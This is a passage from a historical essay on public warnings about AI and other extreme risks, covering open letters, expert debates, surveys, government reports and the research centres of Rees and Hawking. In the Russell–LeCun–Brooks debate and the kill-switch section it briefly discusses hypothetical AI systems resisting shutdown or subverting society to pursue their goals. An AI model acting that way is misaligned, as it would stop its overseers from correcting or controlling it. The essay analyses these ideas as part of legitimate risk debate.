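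The second letter, which Stuart Russell and the Australian researcher Toby Walsh announced on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, was much more definite. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or drones whose targets people select.

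The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that if one major power developed them, the others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare or expensive materials, they would become cheap and common, and would eventually reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories also worried about their own field, since AI weapons might turn the public against AI in general.

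Joy had drawn the same contrast with nuclear materials, and it makes a ban on autonomous weapons just as hard to enforce as a ban on the technologies he warned about. The signatories cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents, though the Soviet Union had broken the biological weapons treaty. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing to a ban.

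Hawking signed this letter too. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the launch. A later count, in a document from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), was 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other people. But the letter is about what people might do with obedient machines. People could sign either letter without accepting Hawking's best-known warning, which was about machines that people could no longer control.

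### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted objection to Hawking's warning came from Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working to prevent overpopulation on Mars. He said that might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

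Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far away. Translation programs had by then processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about jobs. When he repeated the comparison in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it", though he had already been on one in 2009.

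Ng's observation about translation was correct, and machines still need far more examples than people do. But it was a poor predictor of how far machines could get, because developers could supply the examples. The language models that followed used a new neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, but much of the gain came from making the networks larger and training them on more text. Ng may have been right that new ideas were necessary, but they arrived within a couple of years of his remark.

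Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when it will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was wrong, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

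The asteroid comparison answers the claim that the danger is too far off, but not Ng's other objection, that he wouldn't know how to work on it. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path and engineers would know roughly what to build, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like. The better answer was to find useful work that researchers could do on existing systems, as the first open letter had proposed. In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that machine learning systems might cause and experiments that might help prevent them. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later became chief executive of Anthropic.

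Ray Solomonoff had given another reason for starting early, in the 1967 warning that The Conversation quoted. He expected intelligent machines to appear so suddenly that people would have no practical experience with them one month and a very intelligent machine the next. This now looks wrong, because systems improved over several years while hundreds of millions of people used them, which gave researchers the experience Solomonoff thought they would lack. Later steps could still be quicker than the early ones.

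### Understanding people and caring about them

Other researchers doubted that such machines would be dangerous, no matter when they were built. LeCun, then at Facebook, said that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, an argument Hawking had made on Reddit.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it without understanding that it was causing them problems. Russell answered that the machine might understand this but would have no reason to stop if its goals didn't include avoiding those problems.

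Russell is right that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. But he also called this behaviour "inevitable, given the way Brooks defines the issue". That claim is weaker than it sounds, because Brooks's example already assumes that harming people is the best way for the machine to reach its goal. Whether anyone will build such a machine is a separate question. Developers now train language models partly on human judgements of their answers, so what people want has some influence on the models' goals. Neither man's argument can establish how reliable that influence is in a very capable system, because that is an empirical question.

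### A physicist's opinion about computers

Splinter's reporter described Musk and Hawking as people "who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies". This was fair to Hawking, who never did AI research. Russell replied that Hawking was familiar with scientific reasoning, and that nobody could call Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky unqualified, who had all raised concerns. His list shows that the worry didn't begin with outsiders. But Turing, Wiener and Good died long before the systems Ng was talking about existed, so they could hardly have known what those systems could do.

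At least one part of Hawking's argument clearly requires expertise in AI, namely whether current methods can lead to human-level machines. In 2015, someone who knew nothing else would have been wise to trust Ng over Hawking on that question. But specialists had a poor record even there, and knowing how to build today's systems helps only a little in predicting what systems will be like in twenty years. Selman noted that the success of neural networks had come as a surprise and that many researchers had moved away from them.

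Whether people could keep control of a more intelligent machine is partly a technical question and partly a question about companies, governments and war, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Hawking was at least as qualified as they were to judge whether such a machine is physically possible. In 2014 Horvitz started a hundred-year study of AI, which he traced back to the AAAI panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The study's first major report, in 2016, said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complained that the report gave no argument or evidence for this. He was surprised that AI researchers would deny that their own field could reach its long-term goal, and he attributed the denial to tribalism.

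Hawking's lack of expertise in computers was a reason not to believe the warning just because he was a genius, but it didn't refute the argument, most of which he had taken from people who did have that expertise.

### The Luddite Award

On 19 January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI in the previous year. They had won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees, though ITIF (2016) doesn't give the number of voters. The other nominees included several American states that had banned red light cameras, and campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". Hawking and Musk had signed the weapons letter, so two of the nominations arguably covered them.

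ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite, but he argued that talk of doom "spooks policymakers and the public" and would probably reduce support for research that could raise wages and productivity. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb". It also recalled that the main winners for 2014, the year before Musk was named among the culprits, were the states that had stopped his company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers.

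Atkinson's prediction was at least testable, and it failed. Investment in AI rose sharply over the following decade, and some of the money came because of the alarm. In December 2015, shortly before ITIF opened its vote, Musk and others announced OpenAI, partly because they feared the consequences of a single company controlling advanced AI. The better criticism of the warnings is probably that they sped the technology up.

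Russell argued that accidents do a field far more harm than warnings do. He pointed out that from 1991 to 2010 the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. High costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also held nuclear power back. But his main point doesn't depend on how much of the slowdown accidents caused, and an engineer can worry about meltdowns without opposing electricity.

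### Etzioni's survey of the fellows

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the press was paying too much attention to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and decided to ask the experts. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and important contributions to the field. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds at almost everything, from science to dealing with other people, and its only question was when the fellows thought we would achieve it.

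According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them replied, or 41%.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together to get 92.5%, and described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

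Russell, who had taken part in the survey, replied in the same magazine in November with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and used the answers to draw a conclusion about its danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was one of the people most worried. Bostrom didn't think superintelligence was close either, and had written that his argument didn't depend on its being close. Etzioni could have grouped the same answers differently and reported that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

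The question also didn't measure how uncertain people were. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and a 60% chance of its coming later would have had to choose "more than 25 years", the same answer as a fellow who expected it in a thousand years. Yet a 40% chance would be an excellent reason to start preparing.

Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's own survey, which at least included questions about outcomes. He and a colleague had written to the hundred most cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. More than half of those 29 put the chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity at 15% or more, though "bad" included outcomes much milder than extinction. On average, they gave the worst category, existential catastrophe, a probability of about 8%. Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's survey could not show that experts were unworried, but 29 replies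 were too few to show with any precision how worried experts were.

In a larger survey, also in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, was 5%. Most of the people invited didn't answer, and nobody can calculate such a probability properly. Still, the result suggests that the typical researcher was much less alarmed than Hawking but would not have dismissed the danger.

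Dafoe and Russell ended with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about his own subject. But other experts later expected a nuclear reactor in every home, as Brown and Duguid had reminded Joy, so both sides can find examples in the history of nuclear power.

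Etzioni apologised in his response for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. In 2020 he did something more useful and named developments that would make him think general AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four:

- programs that formulate learning problems for themselves
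- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence.

Selman's slides include an example of the last kind, credited to Etzioni. A program reads that a large ball crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, and must say whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now do this easily. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, though not everywhere a person could drive. AI systems do well on written medical cases but have not yet replaced doctors. By Etzioni's standard, some of the signs have appeared and others have partly appeared.

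### What governments wrote from 2016 to 2018

The first detailed government answers came in October 2016. President Obama told *Wired* that most people weren't worrying about the singularity but about whether a machine would take their job, the World Economic Forum reported. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, took much the same view. The report said machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

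In 2003, Congress told officials to consider AI that exceeded human capacity. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a Berkeley research institute that studies AI safety, quotes White House officials' account of machines beyond human control, which could leave people "extinct at worst". The officials attributed the recent attention to influential industry leaders and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

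The 2016 White House OSTP report argued that the government should follow nearly the same policies whether the fears about AI were justified or not. It should deal with the safety and security problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This was reasonable for 2016, when nobody had a more specific proposal ready to become law. But the argument fails if the long-term danger requires special measures. A limit on training the most powerful systems, for example, would make sense if the fears were justified and would be a serious mistake if they weren't. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the January 2015 letter, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency.

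Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The committee had begun its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. In their introduction, the MPs quoted the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors, including the phrase "potentially our worst mistake ever", as one side of a continuing debate.

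In the chapter on safety, the MPs turned Hawking's question about control into an engineering question about how to check that a system does what its designers intended. Innovate UK, a government agency, told them there was no clear way to do this for systems whose behaviour changes over time. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, said his colleagues had put improving performance ahead of understanding their own algorithms. The MPs also described DeepMind's work with Oxford on a "kill switch", a way for people to interrupt a system without it learning to avoid being interrupted.

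This approach was less dramatic than Hawking's and probably more useful, because checking how a system behaves matters for a medical program as well as for a superintelligence. The committee wanted a standing commission on AI. According to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, the committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was too soon for industry-wide rules but said careful scrutiny had to begin at once.

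The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The report concentrated on near-term issues such as data, jobs and bias, and it too advised against general AI regulation at that stage. It proposed five principles for an ethical code, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. Taken literally, this principle would have forbidden much military research, but no British government has made it law.

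### From research to a pause

Some people were calling for stronger measures by the time of the Future of Life Institute's later letters. In 2015 its signatories had asked for research. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, they asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed, and the institute eventually counted more than 31,000 names, but no laboratory paused in 2023 because of the letter. In 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures. Anyone can sign such letters, so the totals are weak evidence of expert opinion.

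Two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, changed their minds about how soon AI might match or surpass people. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer did. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and now believed it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. In May, both men and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

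LeCun did not sign, and in April 2023 he and Ng broadcast a discussion on why a six-month pause was a bad idea. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks and were looking at the same systems, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of the technology.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. President Biden had already ordered developers of such models to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

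By 2026 some of the strongest calls for restraint were coming from inside the companies. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which said that AI systems were starting to help improve themselves across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

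It is odd to hear warnings about AI from people who are racing to build it. They know more than anyone else about the unreleased systems, but rules that slow everyone down would also benefit the companies in the lead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trailed them, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

As of early October 2026, Trump was still refusing to slow the development of AI. Axios reported in September that he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Joy had complained in 2000 that there were no brakes, and Trump was now presenting their absence as policy. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, but the same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super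 Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its title still marked a change, because the White House had said ten years earlier that superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

### Whether the warnings changed anyone's mind

Most of the evidence suggests that progress in AI did more than the warnings to change researchers' views. Joy and Hawking had both spoken publicly years before the 2009 panel, but did not persuade it. In their report, Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil, films and science fiction as sources of public concern, but not Joy or Hawking. Selman later attributed the change of mood mainly to progress in machine perception, and Hinton and Bengio attributed theirs to how quickly language models had improved.

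Hawking's case is close to an experiment, because he gave *Focus* in 2001 and the BBC in 2014 very similar answers about machines and was world-famous both times. The first remark led to a brief argument about genetic engineering, and the second to years of debate among AI researchers. The reactions differed mostly because computers could do more by 2014, though Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks also contributed. That progress was probably also part of the reason Hawking gave the second warning.

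Progress in AI can't fully explain why some researchers became alarmed, because LeCun and Ng saw the same progress and weren't. A person also needs a reason to think that a more capable machine is dangerous. I. J. Good, Bostrom, Russell and others had worked out those reasons before such machines existed. When Hinton began to worry, he could draw on twenty years of discussion about goals and control.

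The average researcher may also have changed less than the famous ones. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, who gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

Hawking added almost nothing to the argument, and his name probably persuaded few specialists. But he helped make the subject respectable by signing the 2015 letters alongside them, and those letters brought money and people into safety research several years before the systems that most needed it were built. Russell and Tegmark would probably have organised the letters without him and drawn somewhat less attention from people outside the field.

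## The research centres that Rees and Hawking helped to found

Rees set up a research centre at Cambridge to study the dangers he had warned about, and was the only one of the three men to found such an organisation. Hawking advised two of the new organisations and spoke at the opening of a third.

| Body | Start | First large sum | Rees's part | Hawking's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Announced 2012, first researchers 2015 | $2.7 million over three years | Co-founder | Adviser |
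| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | $10 million | Adviser | Adviser |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Announced 2015, opened 2016 | £10 million over ten years | Indirect, through his own centre | Speaker at the opening |

### From a taxi to a research centre

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. They talked about global catastrophes and how little research there was on them, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021). They then met Rees, and the three founded the centre in Cambridge. Tallinn recalled that they had three different visions for it: strong links with the British government, more attention for the subject, and deep academic research.

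Tallinn thought the subject lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation. Rees and Cambridge could help with the reputation at once, but the money took much longer. When the founders announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012, it had no premises or long-term funding. Tallinn's donation paid for lectures, workshops and grant applications. The centre reported that its largest application, to the European Research Council, had failed in the final round, and thanked two more private donors for keeping it going.

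The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement. A month later the centre began its first large programme, which Price directed. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the grant as $2,744,668 over three years. According to the project summary, new technologies might put catastrophic power in "dangerously few human hands", as Rees feared, or, in the case of AI, take it out of human hands altogether, as Hawking feared. Rees directed the follow-up project.

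Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist who was one of the early researchers, worried that people would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering". Articles published in her first week, about supermen saving the world and the top ten risks, bore little resemblance to the discussions she was hearing. At the anniversary panel in 2021 she said that a single bioterrorist killing large numbers of people seemed very unlikely for now. The panel also thought that people had perhaps paid too much attention to bioterrorism over the previous twenty years. Rees was on the panel and had done as much as anyone to attract that attention, so the centre's researchers were evidently free to disagree with his book.

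### The grants of 2015

Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, according to iiab.live's *Future of Life Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Volunteers did all its work at first. Its conference and open letter of January 2015 led to its first big donation, $10 million from Elon Musk, who said that seeing so many leading AI researchers agree had persuaded him to give.

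The institute offered $6 million of this for research and asked for proposals. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that in July the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because the institute would otherwise have had to reject good proposals, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (Open Philanthropy Project, 2015).

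Open Philanthropy's money also let the institute fund short projects without leaving some of Musk's money unspent. Musk had required the institute to spend his $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. If it had spent the first year's $2 million on one-year projects, no projects would have been running in the second and third years to use the rest.

The largest award was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That left the other projects with around $150,000 each on average, and the smallest got $20,000. They covered a wide range of questions:

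| Question | Example of a project |
|---|---|
| How can a machine learn what people want? | Inferring human preferences from behaviour, at Berkeley and Oxford |
| How can people find out why a machine made a decision? | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon |
| What should a machine do when it meets something its designers never expected? | Tom Dietterich, Oregon State |
| How can the aims of a superintelligent machine stay aligned with human values? | Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
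| How can AI's effects on the economy stay beneficial? | Michael Webb, Stanford |
| How can people keep control of autonomous weapons? | Heather Roff, $136,000 |

The projects on preferences dealt with the weakest point in the argument Hawking had popularised, the assumption that people will give a powerful machine the wrong goals. Programmers find it very hard to write down everything people care about. A machine that infers what people value from their choices doesn't need a complete list, but it has to allow for people often choosing badly. Otherwise it might infer that a smoker wants lung cancer.

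Dietterich's project was about designing systems that could detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. A program trained on one set of examples may otherwise give confident answers about something quite different. This ability would be useful in a self-driving car as well as in a superintelligence.

The list of applicants also suggests how far opinion had moved. Six years after the AAAI panel played down the fear of losing control of intelligent machines, the association's president, Dietterich, and a past president, Veloso, both accepted grants from a programme that Musk had funded partly because of that fear.

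Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choice of projects but had reservations about the process. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants thought grants of that size too small to justify the work of applying. A few applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was under-represented. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because deep learning produced nearly all the powerful AI systems of the next decade.

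It is hard to say how much the grants achieved. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, and warned that the research might not help. One recipient was AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project, whose surveys are now among the main sources on what AI researchers expect. The grants' clearest effect was that university researchers could openly apply for money to study AI safety. But the sums were tiny compared with spending on building AI. In December 2015, five months after the institute announced the awards, Musk and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, about 140 times the total awarded.

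### A centre for AI alone

That same month, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for a centre devoted to AI. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists the partners as Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price ran the centre from Cambridge, and it opened on 19 October 2016. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* lists launching the AI centre among its achievements, and Rees is connected with the AI centre mainly through that role.

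Hawking said at the centre's opening that its research would be "crucial to the future of our civilisation and of our species", according to the University of Cambridge (2016). No one could have known that before the research began, but his presence made it easier for the centre to get noticed.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* explains that the new centre's remit covered the short-term effects of AI as well as superintelligence. The new centre also had ten years of funding, which made it much more secure than Rees's centre had been at the start.

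### Rees in the House of Lords

Rees could also influence policy from his seat in the House of Lords. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the Lords appointed a committee, which included Rees, to examine how the government assesses and prepares for national disasters. A minister later described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

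The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. It had heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. The members found the government's planning too secretive, too centralised and too inflexible. They thought officials spent too much effort trying to forecast particular disasters, and should concentrate on making the country better able to cope with whatever happened. According to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*, they wanted "generalised resilience", with every part of society able to respond.

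This advice to build general resilience was good for the dangers Rees had in mind, since nobody can give a reliable probability for an engineered plague or a failure of advanced AI. Spare hospital beds and food stocks help in many kinds of emergency. But general resilience mostly helps people survive a disaster. It does little to stop someone from causing one, and hospital beds would not help against an AI that nobody can switch off.

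The committee also wanted a new office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer. UK ministers had answered the recommendations by March 2022 in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, partly by pointing to work already under way. They did not create the office in the form the committee proposed, but later that year they appointed a head of resilience and published a national framework.

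The next national risk register, published in August 2023, described 89 risks and was more open than earlier ones. In the assessment behind it, officials judged the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, instead of two as before. The longer period applied to what Rees calls bioerror, but officials still used two years for deliberate attacks, including bioterror.

How far ahead planners look can decide whether a rare disaster seems worth preparing for. An event with a one in 500 chance each year has about a 0.4% chance of happening within two years, 1% within five and 18% within a century. Planners who look only two years ahead can reasonably rank it near the bottom of their list every time, and so never prepare for it.

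The register also mentioned AI, but mostly as a long-term problem that could make other risks worse. Rees deserves only part of the credit for the changes, because Covid-19 had exposed failings across the whole system and the Royal Academy of Engineering had separately reviewed the government's methods. He wasn't satisfied with the result. In the Lords debate on the report in January 2023, he said that "we are still in denial" about new "mega-threats", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

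### Who pays and who decides

Critics of these centres have complained that a few rich people pay for them. When the Cambridge centre secured its funding for 2019 to 2024, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked ten donors by name in *Fundraising Success*. Tallinn had helped to found or fund at least three of them: he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and had given large sums to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The other donors included a Cambridge trust and a foundation concerned with climate change, so the centre did not depend on him alone.

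Tallinn has also invested in companies whose products worry him. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said he wants such companies to have investors who care about safety. That may well be his motive, but he also profits if they succeed.

The Future of Life Institute became rich through a single gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative American research group, puts the gift at $665.8 million, more than sixty times Musk's. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that the gift came without conditions and that the institute takes no money from Big Tech. It also mentions more than 1,800 donations from many donors, but their number means little when Buterin's is so much larger than the rest. A large endowment protects the staff from having to please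 future donors, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the institute can make them change course.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Rees's centre, published a more fundamental criticism in the paper "Democratising Risk". They argued that a small group of like-minded people had built their values into the study of existential risk. Bostrom's definition, for example, depends on what counts as humanity's potential. Someone who thinks that potential includes filling the galaxy with people might consider it a catastrophe if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for a million years and never left. Most people haven't been asked about this and would probably disagree.

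Cremer and Kemp thought this mattered because researchers in the field advise governments, and their advice might include intrusive surveillance or faster development of some technologies. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from any one view of the ideal future, bring in people with other backgrounds, and involve the public in decisions, for example through citizens' assemblies. Langdon Winner had asked Congress to do something similar for nanotechnology in 2003.

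Open Philanthropy's account of the 2015 grants provides some evidence for the charge of narrowness. Five applicants had links to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where one of Open Philanthropy's decision-makers was a research associate. The director of another applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was the technical adviser who helped to assess the first round. Open Philanthropy disclosed all these ties itself and thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality. Disclosing the ties did not bring in anybody new, though some were unavoidable in a field with so few people.

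The best reply to the criticism of the definition is that people can want to prevent eight billion deaths without sharing Bostrom's hopes for the galaxy. The Cambridge centre describes its aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", with no mention of lost potential. This reply answers the objection for much of what the centre's researchers do. It doesn't help decide how to divide money between reducing a one in a million chance of extinction and fighting malaria, because that depends on how much the lives of future people count.

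Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had warned them the paper might cost them and their institutions funding. Outsiders can't easily check how widespread that fear was. In at least one case, criticism did not lead to exclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which describes a $1 million grant to the Cambridge centre, lists among the centre's achievements a paper on catastrophic climate change with Kemp as lead author.

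Other critics think these bodies neglect people whom AI is already hurting. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it was worrying about imaginary machines while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power. They were right that the institute had become known for warning about distant dangers. But the two concerns need not compete, and survey experiments have found little sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Some remedies also overlap, since inspectors who can examine a model for dangerous abilities can also examine it for bias.

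Kemp doesn't treat present harms and collapse as separate subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, his research suggests that societies rarely collapse from a single cause, and his main worry about AI is that it could make surveillance and inequality much worse. On this view, even people who mainly want to prevent collapse would be wrong to neglect present harms.

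### Joy's fund for pandemic defence

Joy did not found an institute. He left Sun in 2003 and joined Kleiner Perkins, a leading Californian venture capital firm, in 2005. In February 2006, four months after his article with Kurzweil on the 1918 virus, the firm announced a $200 million fund for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. Joy was one of the partners behind the fund, which was more than seventy times the size of the Cambridge centre's first large grant.

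Joy had dismissed defences in 2000, so the fund clearly marked a change in his position. It also had to make money, and few customers apart from governments will buy a drug for a pandemic that hasn't started.

BioCryst, a drug company in which the firm invested, illustrates the problem. American regulators authorised its influenza drug, peramivir, for emergency use during the 2009 pandemic and approved it fully in 2014. But the government had spent more than $200 million on developing it, as much as the whole fund was worth. The investors helped to produce a treatment, which the research centres could not have done, but they depended on public money.

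Joy later put more of his effort into clean energy and new materials, including batteries. No organisation took up his remedy, relinquishment, as its purpose, so there was nobody to work out the details he had left vague.

### The centres in 2026

All three bodies still exist, though their survival was not guaranteed. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024 after years of conflict with the faculty that housed it, although donors wanted to support it. The two Cambridge centres now belong to the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023. The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant would be running out at about this time.

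Rees's centre has worked to become an ordinary part of the university. A master's course in global risk and resilience, with its first students due in October 2025, is the first full-time postgraduate course of its kind, according to a University of Cambridge job advertisement. The centre's current director, S. M. Amadae, a specialist in nuclear security, published a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons with her colleagues in May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. She thinks a new arms race may have begun and that most of the people who understood the last one have gone.

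The centre's researchers have also published a report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI. According to Anadolu Agency, they considered cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger, because AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to many more people. Rees had earlier made the same argument about individuals with too much power, but in 2003 he treated AI as secondary to biology.

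The Future of Life Institute now has more than 35 full-time staff and spends much of its effort on campaigning, some of it about harms that have already happened. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps, according to its website. The plans include training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

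## What the press reported and what the public believed

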